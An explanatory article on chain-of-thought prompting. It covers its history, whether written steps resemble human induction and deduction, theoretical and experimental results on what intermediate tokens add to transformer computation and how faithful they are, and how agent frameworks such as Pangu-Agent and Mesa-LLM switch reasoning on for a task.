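# Chain-of-thought prompting as a reasoning module, and whether it mirrors human induction and deduction

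## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what is claimed for it

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Models of the early 2020s usually answered directly when given only a question. A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes between the prompt and the answer, and each sentence or stage of that text is a written step.

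Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. Developers have since trained their models to write out reasoning steps without being prompted, and people who build AI agents now treat this as a component they can switch on or off depending on the task. Researchers often describe the written steps as a counterpart of human induction and deduction.

### One word problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of prompting a model to solve an arithmetic problem. The problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts began with a solved example, in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer to the example, 11, and the model likewise gave only an answer for the apples, 27,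 which is wrong. The chain-of-thought prompt also included the working for the example: Roger started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With this prompt, the model wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the right answer.

Few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few solved examples, was already standard practice. Wei and colleagues left the model unchanged and only added a chain of thought between each example's question and its answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five collections of maths word problems. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where chain-of-thought prompting raised the share that Google's PaLM model solved from about 18% to about 57%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained on the task and paired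 with a second model to check its solutions.

The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the technique helped very little or made performance worse.

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the solved examples. For the apples problem, their prompt would contain the question followed by the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model would continue by writing out its working. Because the working doesn't reliably end in a form that a program can score, a second prompt would repeat everything so far and add "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model would fill in a number.

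The table gives their results with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

| What the prompt contained | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

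Adding one stock sentence to the question worked much better than giving eight solved examples without working. Examples with working did better still, but on GSM8K the sentence alone produced most of the improvement over the bare question. So the models could already produce useful working and mainly needed a prompt to start. These figures are old and come from weak models on easy problems, but they still shape how people discuss the technique.

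### From prompt to default, and from default to module

In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) divide the development of reasoning in language models into three stages. Models first guessed answers directly, then users prompted them to think, and then developers trained them to think. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and software rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. Over many problems, the model learns to write the kind of text that tends to precede correct answers. Xiao and Zhu name OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. Both models write long chains in which they try out approaches, recheck earlier steps and correct mistakes, without needing a special phrase in the prompt.

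A model of this kind is called a reasoning model. Xiao and Zhu observe that many of them apply a long thinking process to every query, easy or hard, which is slow and expensive. So the practical question is no longer only how to get a chain of thought out of a model, as it was in 2022, but also when to do without one. Some models offer a thinking mode, in which they write a chain of thought first, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer at once. With adaptive thinking, the model determines whether to think and for how long.

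The choice comes up repeatedly in agents. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as an artificial entity that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts. In the agents discussed here, a language model makes the decisions. It repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and sees the result, and each pass through this loop is a turn. A reasoning module is the part of the system that has the model write a chain of thought between the observation and the action, and a designer can turn it on or off.

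Wei and colleagues included an early example of written steps before action in a set of instructions for a robot. A person asks for something that isn't a fruit. The example solution first explains that the user wants something to eat, that an energy bar is not a fruit, and that the robot will therefore bring one. The plan is then to find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, and put it down. The plan is complete without the explanation, so a designer can think of the explanation as a separable part, but the model might not have produced the same plan without it. Written steps are also a different unit from turns, since a single turn can contain dozens of steps or none.

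### Kinds of inference and speeds of thought

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), a survey of the early work, explains the standard kinds of inference with everyday examples. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. If all mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, then all whales have kidneys. Induction infers a general rule or a likely new case from observed cases. Someone who has only ever seen wings on birds might see another winged creature and conclude that it is probably a bird. The creature could turn out to be a bat, but that wouldn't mean they had reasoned badly. Abduction infers the best explanation for an observation. If a car won't start and there is a puddle under the engine, the radiator is probably leaking.

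The apple problem is deduction in everyday language, since 9 is the only answer consistent with the numbers in the question. Huang and Chang remark that in papers on language models, "reasoning" usually refers to informal reasoning of some sort, though this is not always stated. The best-known early results for CoT come from arithmetic, so they are largely about deduction and can't simply be assumed to hold for induction.

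A second division, from psychology, concerns how people think. System 1 is fast and automatic and takes little effort, as when someone recognises a friend's voice on the phone. System 2 is slow, conscious and stepwise, as when someone works out how to split a restaurant bill. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the terms, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in 2011.

Kojima and colleagues used "system-1" and "system-2" to describe tasks. They wrote that large models did well on intuitive, single-step system-1 tasks but struggled with system-2 tasks, which call for slow, multi-step reasoning. Xiao and Zhu instead say that a model is doing System 1 thinking when it answers in a single pass, and System 2 thinking when it uses extra computation to write intermediate steps. They add that System 1 is generally sufficient for inductive tasks, but that complex deductive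 and abductive tasks require CoT prompting or reinforcement learning to activate the model's latent abilities.

That pairing of induction with fast thought and deduction with slow thought doesn't follow from the definitions. An inference is deductive if its premises guarantee its conclusion, whereas System 1 thought is defined by speed and lack of effort. Most people see at once that whales must have kidneys, which is a deduction, while a scientist may need years to find the rule behind a set of measurements. Xiao and Zhu's example of an inductive task is simple question answering, which looks more like recalling a fact than working out a rule from cases. The pairing may still be roughly right about language models, but experiments would have to show it.

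### How the comparison with people arose

Wei and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting to human thinking when they introduced it. They asked readers to consider their own thinking on a multi-step maths problem, and said their goal was for models to generate a similar chain of thought. They used the same comparison to defend the name. They conceded that the text resembles a worked solution, but argued that "chain of thought" better conveys that it mimics a step-by-step thought process for reaching an answer, whereas solutions and explanations typically come after the answer.

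Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a chain of thought "emulates the thought processes of human reasoners", but that this does not settle whether the network is actually reasoning, which they left as an open question. Huang and Chang quoted that qualification later the same year and reviewed the evidence for and against reasoning in language models. High scores might come from heuristics, since a programmer can often write simple rules that do very well on the same benchmarks. The written steps may be incorrect or inconsistent, so a model might produce a response that looks like reasoning without reasoning step by step. Some of the models' errors resembled human errors, but Huang and Chang thought this evidence too weak to establish that models behave as people do.

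The literature on agents adopted the vocabulary of human reasoning. Xi and colleagues call deduction, induction and abduction the primary forms of reasoning commonly recognised in intellectual work. In the next sentence they say that reasoning is crucial to agents "like humans", and in the following paragraph they present CoT as a method that elicits it. They never quite assert that a chain of thought carries out these three kinds of inference as a person does, but a reader could easily think so, because the passage moves from forms of human reasoning to CoT without evidence about which kinds of inference CoT produces.

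Later writers differ in how far they accept the comparison with human reasoning. In *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Tang and Kejriwal (2024) reviewed studies that gave models established psychological tests and compared their scores with people's. They concluded that GPT-4 shows deliberative reasoning akin to human System 2. But they prefer to call what they find in models cognitive "patterns" rather than processes, because the likeness is in behaviour and the mechanisms obviously differ from those in people, at least at the neural level. Xiao and Zhu's System 2 comparison is bolder because it describes what the model is doing when it writes, though they too discuss later in their chapter whether language models truly reason.

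### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the confusion about chain-of-thought prompting comes from conflating three claims, any of which can be true when another is false: that a chain of thought improves results, that its steps resemble human inference, and that its steps are the computation that produces the answer.

Better results don't require sound steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to correct answers. The reasoning was logically and mathematically correct in 48 of them, but the other two reached the right number by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. Huang and Chang describe a more awkward finding from Wang and colleagues, that models could still reason their way to answers when the solved examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning. It seemed to matter more that the example steps were relevant to the question and in the right order.

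Human-looking steps also do not guarantee better results. In Kojima and colleagues' main comparison, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Yet when they read the chains, they found that many were logically correct or contained only mistakes that a person could understand.

The claim about the underlying computation is the hardest to judge by reading the written steps. A pupil could copy the answer 9 from a neighbour and then fill in 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 so that the page looks right. The working would be correct and just what a person would write, but it would have played no part in producing the answer. A model could do something similar if its internal activations had already determined the answer before it wrote the first step. Conversely, a model might depend entirely on intermediate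 notes in a shorthand that no person would use or follow.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the chain is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The pupil's page is highly plausible but not at all faithful. Wei and colleagues checked their 50 chains for logical errors, which is relevant to plausibility but doesn't show whether the chains were faithful.

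Another of their experiments bears indirectly on faithfulness. They changed the examples so that the chain of thought came after the answer, where it could no longer influence it, and performance fell back to about the level of ordinary prompting. The benefit therefore depended on writing the steps first, so inventing steps to justify an answer already chosen can't fully explain how those models solved those problems. But the steps can influence an answer and still leave out much of what produced it. Finding out how much they leave out requires tests that alter the steps or the question.

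Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but noted that fully characterising the computation remained an open question. Xiao and Zhu go further, arguing that because the model writes down its thought process, people can read it, check the logic and find exactly where a mistake occurred. People can find mistakes in the text this way, but whether they can also find mistakes in the computation depends on how faithfully the text reflects it.

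## What written steps add to a model's computation

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the design of a transformer explains much of what a chain of thought can do for it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what these networks can and can't compute. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

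A model applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the question is easy or hard. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but if each stage of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the stages have to happen in order. A model that answers without writing out steps has to fit all of those stages into its layers.

Writing out steps gets around this limit. The software adds each new token to the text and runs the model on the longer text, so the first layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute. A model with 80 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can put a calculation through about 8,000 layers in sequence. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The model can also use vectors from earlier positions when it computes later tokens, but each layer has access only to vectors from the layer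 below it, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token.

### A worked example: running parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A person can find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 by starting with 0 and flipping it only at each 1.

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

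The final entry is 0, which is correct because the string has four 1s. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current bit, so a model that writes out the second row needs at most one flip per token, however long the string is. The row also stores intermediate results, so the model no longer needs the first four bits after writing the fourth entry.

Without the row, the model has to combine all six bits within its layers. Six bits are easy, but the string can grow while the number of layers stays the same. But a network could also find parity without going step by step, by counting all the 1s in parallel and then checking whether the total is even. So it takes a proof to show that a transformer needs written steps, and the proofs depend on details of the transformer.

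### What the theorems prove

The proofs compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with the input size. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

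As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a transformer that answers without written steps stays within AC⁰ if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰. Such a transformer therefore can't compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings at fixed precision, but the theorems don't rule this out at logarithmic precision.

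Harder problems are probably beyond both kinds of transformer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses circuit complexity to prove impossibility results, and also proves positive results for chain of thought. It covers arithmetic, linear equations and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from solutions to smaller subproblems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes one of these results as showing that transformers can solve a modular arithmetic problem with a chain of thought but likely can't without one. This is only likely because such results rely on the unproved conjecture that certain larger classes of problems differ from TC⁰.

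Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of written steps it may take for an input of length *n*.

| Steps allowed | For *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably exclude deciding whether a directed network has a path between two points |
| Logarithmic in *n* | about 10 | Little more, and still probably not the path problem |
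| Linear in *n* | about 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do |
| Polynomial in *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in, as in the running parity. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help, so on their analysis so few steps add almost nothing.

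These results assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and chain. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, a rule that stops each position from attending to itself, and a slightly modified normalisation step. Later work has removed some of the idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that a transformer with ordinary attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine (the standard model of a general computer) if its chain has no length limit.

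*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the case of fixed precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the paper showed that CoT lets a constant-depth transformer solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite the same work for the result that a fixed-precision transformer with only logarithmically many steps stays in AC⁰, so it still can't compute parity.

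The positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a model would write a suitable chain when one is available to it. They also count steps without accounting for the computation required, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The impossibility theorems apply more directly to trained models, because training can't find weights that don't exist. But they concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large model might handle every input of practical length without written steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to the behaviour of real trained models is a central challenge for the field.

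### One chain out of many

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same question can lead to many different chains. If *x* is the question, *c* a chain and *y* an answer, the probability of getting that answer is

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(y|x,c).

The total probability of answer *y* is the sum, over every possible chain, of the probability that the model writes that chain multiplied by the probability that it then answers *y*. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ chains of just 100 tokens. In ordinary use, the model writes one chain and answers from it, using a single sample in place of the sum.

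Suppose a model facing the cafeteria problem writes a correct chain 60% of the time and gets 9. In 25% of cases it leaves out the new apples and gets 3, and in 15% it adds all the numbers and gets 49. In a procedure called self-consistency, the software samples several chains independently and picks the most common answer. With 11 chains, 9 gets a majority about 75% of the time, and it can also win without one. With more chains, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability in the formula. Self-consistency helps only if the right answer is the most probable one. If most chains make the same mistake, voting makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

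The same kind of sampling can measure how much an individual step contributes. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off chains after each step, had Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters continue each one 50 times, and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare. In one geometry solution, two steps used similar words to suggest there might be an error. The first left the chance of reaching the original answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, increased it from about 52% to about 94%.

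Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode raised the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely at every step. For the smallest model, the share rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking mode works mainly by getting more problems effectively solved before the response begins. That conclusion seems to me stronger than the measurements support, because the new continuations also contained chains of thought.

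 A high starting probability shows that most chains lead to the right answer, and the model might still fail without one.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Writing out the steps would gain nothing if a model's direct answers already matched the probabilities in the formula's sum. One reason they fall short is the model's limited depth. Another is that the training data may never have included the question and the answer together.

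Suppose that heavy rain in the hills makes a river high with probability 0.9, and that the valley road floods with probability 0.8 when the river is high and 0.1 when it isn't. Some of a model's training texts cover the rain and the river, and others cover the river and the road, but none cover both the rain and the road. If the model has to predict flooding directly from the rain, it has no examples to learn from and may fall back on how often the road floods in general. If it first writes down whether the river is high, it has examples of both steps. Averaged over whether the river is high or not, the chance of a flood is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. This works because the rain affects the road only through the river.

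In *Why Think Step by Step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proved that intermediate steps reduce error in a simple case where variables form a chain and each training example shows only neighbouring ones. They then trained a language model on samples from more complicated networks of variables, each showing only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the samples grouped together variables that strongly influence each other, a property they call the locality of experience. The benefit here comes from connecting pieces of knowledge, and the calculation itself can be trivial.

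### Dots in place of reasoning

In the parity and river examples, the steps help because of the information they contain. Extra tokens might also help regardless of their content, since each one gives the network more room to compute in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by training small transformers to write a row of dots before answering.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns. A chain of thought for this task lists the sum of every pair. A model can do the same work at positions that contain only dots. At each one, one layer can add a pair of inputs, and the next can check whether a third input completes the triple. The final position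 then collects the results.

The model had 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of six items, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. In an easier task, the model had to count matching pairs after undoing a code that appeared only at the end of the input. It scored 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought.

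But the models learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of the training examples contained real chains of thought, made up of calculations that the model could do in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%. When they used chains in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as they usually do in ordinary written reasoning, the model failed in eight of nine runs to transfer what it had learned to the dots.

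Filler tokens are also limited in theory, because dots are the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens remains in TC⁰, whereas a chain of informative tokens can take it beyond that class. Filler adds parallel computation but not the serial computation that the running parity row adds. In 2023 tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but this may not hold for newer models.

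### Reasoning from the wrong maze

A chain can also look like reasoning yet have nothing to do with the question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Its training examples included traces from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A trace records each cell the algorithm adds to its list of candidates and each cell it finishes with, so a program can check every line.

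Valmeekam and colleagues trained one version of the model on mazes and answers alone, a second with correct traces added, and a third with traces swapped at random between mazes. All three training sets had correct answers. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on large amounts of text, which they fine-tuned on traces written in English sentences. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, first in mazes like those in training and then in unfamiliar, cave-like ones.

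| Training examples | Small model, familiar | Small model, caves | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 98.0% | 38.1% |

On familiar mazes, the small model trained on swapped traces, which came from other mazes, did about as well as the one trained on correct traces and far better than the one trained without traces. The swapped-trace model never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze it was given. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, raising the swapped-trace model to 99.5% on familiar mazes and the correct-trace model to 89.6%.

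It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help so much. The extra positions might provide room for hidden computation, as the dots do, but Pfau and colleagues' models couldn't learn to use dots without training on relevant chains. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens may work like additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely. They also found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. The result doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the mazes have a fixed size and the model writes the answer itself one token at a time.

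The results for Qwen3-8B are quite different. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on five types of maze. Training on swapped traces led to lower accuracy than training on correct traces on all five, and lower than training on answers alone on four. On one type with long corridors, accuracy was 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with answers alone. So the content of the traces seems to have mattered for the larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with the main experiment, and emphasise that swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of familiar mazes. But training on answers alone improved on it just as much. They also note that Qwen may already have trained on mazes and needed only to learn the answer format, which would leave little for any trace to add on the easier types.

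### Stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate how a chain of thought can be useful without being an explanation. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain whatever they need for the next round, but it needn't record how they worked anything out, and the words may be in a private code.

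In computing terms, the tokens are the state of the process, meaning the information that one round passes to the next. Models cache some of their earlier vectors to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute all of these from the tokens. Written steps therefore differ from a person's notes, which supplement a memory that persists between notes.

The parity row shows how state can differ from an explanation. A model that processed two bits at a time would write only 1, 1, 0, and a reader would have to guess what happened in between. Even the full row gives the result of each flip without showing how the network carried it out. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to make a similar point about codes. Each number in this sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, depends on the earlier ones. A program could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract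 ten when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still calculate correctly.

This argument shows only that large models could use private codes, not that they commonly do. Levy and colleagues discuss a reason why they might not. Models first learn from huge amounts of human text, in which later sentences usually follow from the ordinary meaning of earlier ones. That may make it easier for a model to store its state in words with their ordinary meanings. The small models in the dot and maze experiments were trained from scratch on a single artificial task, so their insensitivity to meaning may not carry over to models that have learned from language. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that it carries over poorly.

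Size and pretraining don't guarantee readable steps, though. Much of the training of reasoning models rewards only the final answer, whatever text leads to it. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, not that they need one. When a problem requires more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform, the tokens must at least carry information about intermediate results. This rules out dots and traces from the wrong maze, but a parity row with every 0 and 1 reversed would still work.

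## How designers switch chain of thought on for a task

Written reasoning steps help an agent only if they change what it does next. The designer of a reasoning module therefore has to decide when the model writes these steps and how the software finds the chosen action in the model's output. Poor choices here can make the reasoning seem to have failed even when it was good.

### Thinking and acting in Pangu-Agent

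Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2023), in *Pangu-Agent*, described a software framework that keeps thinking and acting in separate functions. Intrinsic functions change only the agent's memory, and extrinsic functions produce actions in the outside world. Thinking, planning, reflecting on mistakes, using a tool and talking to another agent all count as intrinsic. Each of these functions takes the observations and actions so far, together with the current memory, and returns a new memory. A designer can nest them. With two functions, the memory on turn *t* is

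MEM_t = μ₂(o, a, μ₁(o, a, MEM_{t−1})),

where *o* stands for the observations so far, *a* for the earlier actions, and μ₁ and μ₂ for the functions, such as one that reflects and one that thinks.

The agent then acts in three stages. A prompt generator turns the observations and memory into text, the language model writes a response, and a parser extracts an action the environment can carry out. In a household game, a thinking function might add to memory that the notebook is probably on the desk. The agent acts on this note only if the model reads it and then writes "go to desk" in a form the parser recognises.

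The simplest way to switch on chain of thought is to change a configuration variable called cot_type. This replaces direct prompting with zero-shot CoT, which adds an instruction to think step by step, without changing the rest of the agent. The model then writes its steps and its action in a single response.

A designer can also leave the choice to the model through a component called DecisionFlow. On every turn, the software lists the available methods and instructs the model to pick the most helpful one. Christianos and colleagues used this to build their version of ReAct, a 2022 method that mixes thoughts with actions. The agent first adds the new observation to its memory. The model then chooses between "think and act" and "act". If it picks the first, it writes a thought into memory, and otherwise the thinking function does nothing. Either way, the extrinsic function then picks an action.

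In their tests, all seven models had a lower average score with this option than with worked examples alone. GPT-3.5, for example, fell from 49.9 to 45.8. But the worked examples stayed in the prompt, so the models might have written out some reasoning even when they chose not to take the extra thinking step. Christianos and colleagues also caution that their versions of published methods are not always faithful, because they removed the task-specific details. These results may not apply to models that have learned when to think.

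### Seven models on six tasks

Christianos and colleagues tested the cot_type setting on seven models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, with three runs for each combination of model, task and prompt. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but few tests show as clearly that the same setting can help on one task and hurt on another.

Two of the six tasks were multi-turn games. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by typing commands, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a small grid of coloured objects. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from Wikipedia passages. HumanEval involves writing a short computer program, which the software then runs against a set of tests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

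The table shows GPT-3.5's average scores out of 100 with four kinds of prompt.

| Task | Question only | "Think step by step" | Examples, answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4.7 | 24.7 | 12.7 | 40.3 |
| BabyAI | 28.3 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K | 69.2 | 65.8 | 35.0 | 66.4 |
| HotpotQA | 32.8 | 25.8 | 45.3 | 40.5 |
| WebShop | 22.5 | 6.9 | 34.4 | 38.9 |
| HumanEval | 58.2 | 17.8 | 66.5 | 63.1 |

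When the prompt had no examples, the instruction to think step by step raised the scores on both games and lowered the other four. GPT-3.5's HumanEval score fell by more than two thirds. Adding worked reasoning to prompts that had examples raised four scores and lowered the other two slightly.

The GSM8K result is misleading because the "question only" setting didn't turn the chain of thought off. Christianos and colleagues explain that models wrote out intermediate steps for these problems without being told to, probably because similar problems on the internet come with worked solutions. The drop from 69.2 to 65.8 is therefore between two prompts that both produced working. The prompts with examples give a better test. GPT-3.5 scored 66.4 when the examples included the working, but when they contained only answers it copied that style and scored 35.0, though that score varied a lot between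 runs.

GPT-3.5 was also unusual. The next table counts how many of the seven models had a higher average score with CoT.

| Task | Better with "think step by step" than with the question only | Better with worked examples than with answer-only examples |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 7 | 6 |
| BabyAI | 6 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 7 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 3 |
| WebShop | 2 | 4 |
| HumanEval | 2 | 3 |

These counts include some differences that are much smaller than the variation between runs, such as Llama 2-13B's increase from 0 to 0.7 on ALFWorld. Even so, the split between the tasks is clear. Nearly every model did better with CoT on arithmetic and the two games, but fewer than half did on question answering and programming with either kind of prompt.

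Arithmetic fits the idea that written steps store intermediate results, since each step needs the number from the one before. The games may benefit in the same way if the agent's thoughts record what it has already done. But a task with many turns won't necessarily benefit, since WebShop also has many turns and its results were mixed.

### Worse reasoning or unreadable output

A model can reason well and still score badly if the parser can't use what it wrote. HumanEval is especially sensitive to this because the software runs a single response and gives a correct program with the wrong indentation zero. Christianos and colleagues attributed the smaller models' low HumanEval scores to structural errors of this kind. An instruction to think step by step invites the model to mix explanation with code, which could easily cause the same problem in GPT-3.5.

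Worked examples offer a rough way to separate the two explanations, because they show the model what a response with reasoning should look like. CoT lowered GPT-3.5's HumanEval score by 40.4 points without examples but by only 3.4 points with them, which is about the size of the variation between runs. If CoT harmed GPT-3.5's reasoning equally in both cases, then about 37 of the 40 points came from something else that the examples fixed, most likely output format. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of format, because worked examples also show the model how to reason about a programming problem.

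Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. In a two-agent version of HumanEval, one copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the program and could ask another copy for help. The model scored 28.8 with the direct prompt and 30.5 with zero-shot CoT, so thinking step by step doesn't always ruin its code. The comparison is imperfect because both scores are far below the 58.2 that GPT-3.5 reached alone. Christianos and colleagues also don't report how many programs failed to run and how many ran but gave wrong results, which we would need to know to settle the question.

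On WebShop, CoT lowered the score by 15.6 points without examples but raised it by 4.5 with them, so format could account for the entire fall. Truncation may also have contributed, because WebShop's pages are long and the software has to cut the prompt to fit the model's limit. A method that adds a written reflection on every turn scored only 0.9, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to this truncation. It is a less convincing explanation for zero-shot CoT, because worked examples also lengthen the prompt, yet GPT-3.5 got its best result of the four prompts with them.

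On HotpotQA, by contrast, CoT lowered the score by 7.0 points without examples and 4.8 with them, so by the same reasoning the examples removed only about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be because the model's answers were actually worse. Worse reasoning is therefore a strong explanation for GPT-3.5 on only one of the six tasks, although it seemed to be on four when looking at the scores alone.

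### Other ways to build the switch

Mesa-LLM, a toolkit for simulations with language-model agents, avoids much of the format problem by using separate calls. According to its *Reasoning System* documentation, a designer chooses a reasoning strategy by naming a class when creating the agent. The listed classes are CoT, ReAct and a planning method called ReWOO, and the designer can switch between them by changing one argument.

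In Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.reasoning.cot*, the CoT class gives the model the agent's persona, memories and current observation, and asks for four numbered thoughts and an action. The thoughts should cover an initial reading of the situation, what memory adds, alternatives or risks, and the final decision with its justification. The model can't use tools during this call. The software saves the text to memory and passes it to a second call, in which the model can use tools to carry out the action. Since the action comes from the second call, the model can write its thoughts freely without spoiling the action's format. But every turn needs two calls, even when the decision is trivial.

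The documentation also shows ReWOO making one plan for three steps of the simulation. This takes less computation because the agent reasons less often, but the agent may keep following a plan that the latest observation has made outdated.

Rama, Mei and Zhang's *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* (2025) lets designers switch chain of thought on by choosing an agent. The CoT agent puts "Let's approach this step by step:" in front of the user's request, while a baseline chatbot sends the request without asking for intermediate reasoning. The paper presents the baseline as a control for measuring the benefit of more elaborate prompts, but reports no scores for either agent. Its formula for the CoT agent simplifies what a model does by making each step depend only on the previous one and the answer only on the last step, whereas a transformer can use the question and all the earlier steps. The paper's ReAct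 agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation, and each observation informs the next thought.

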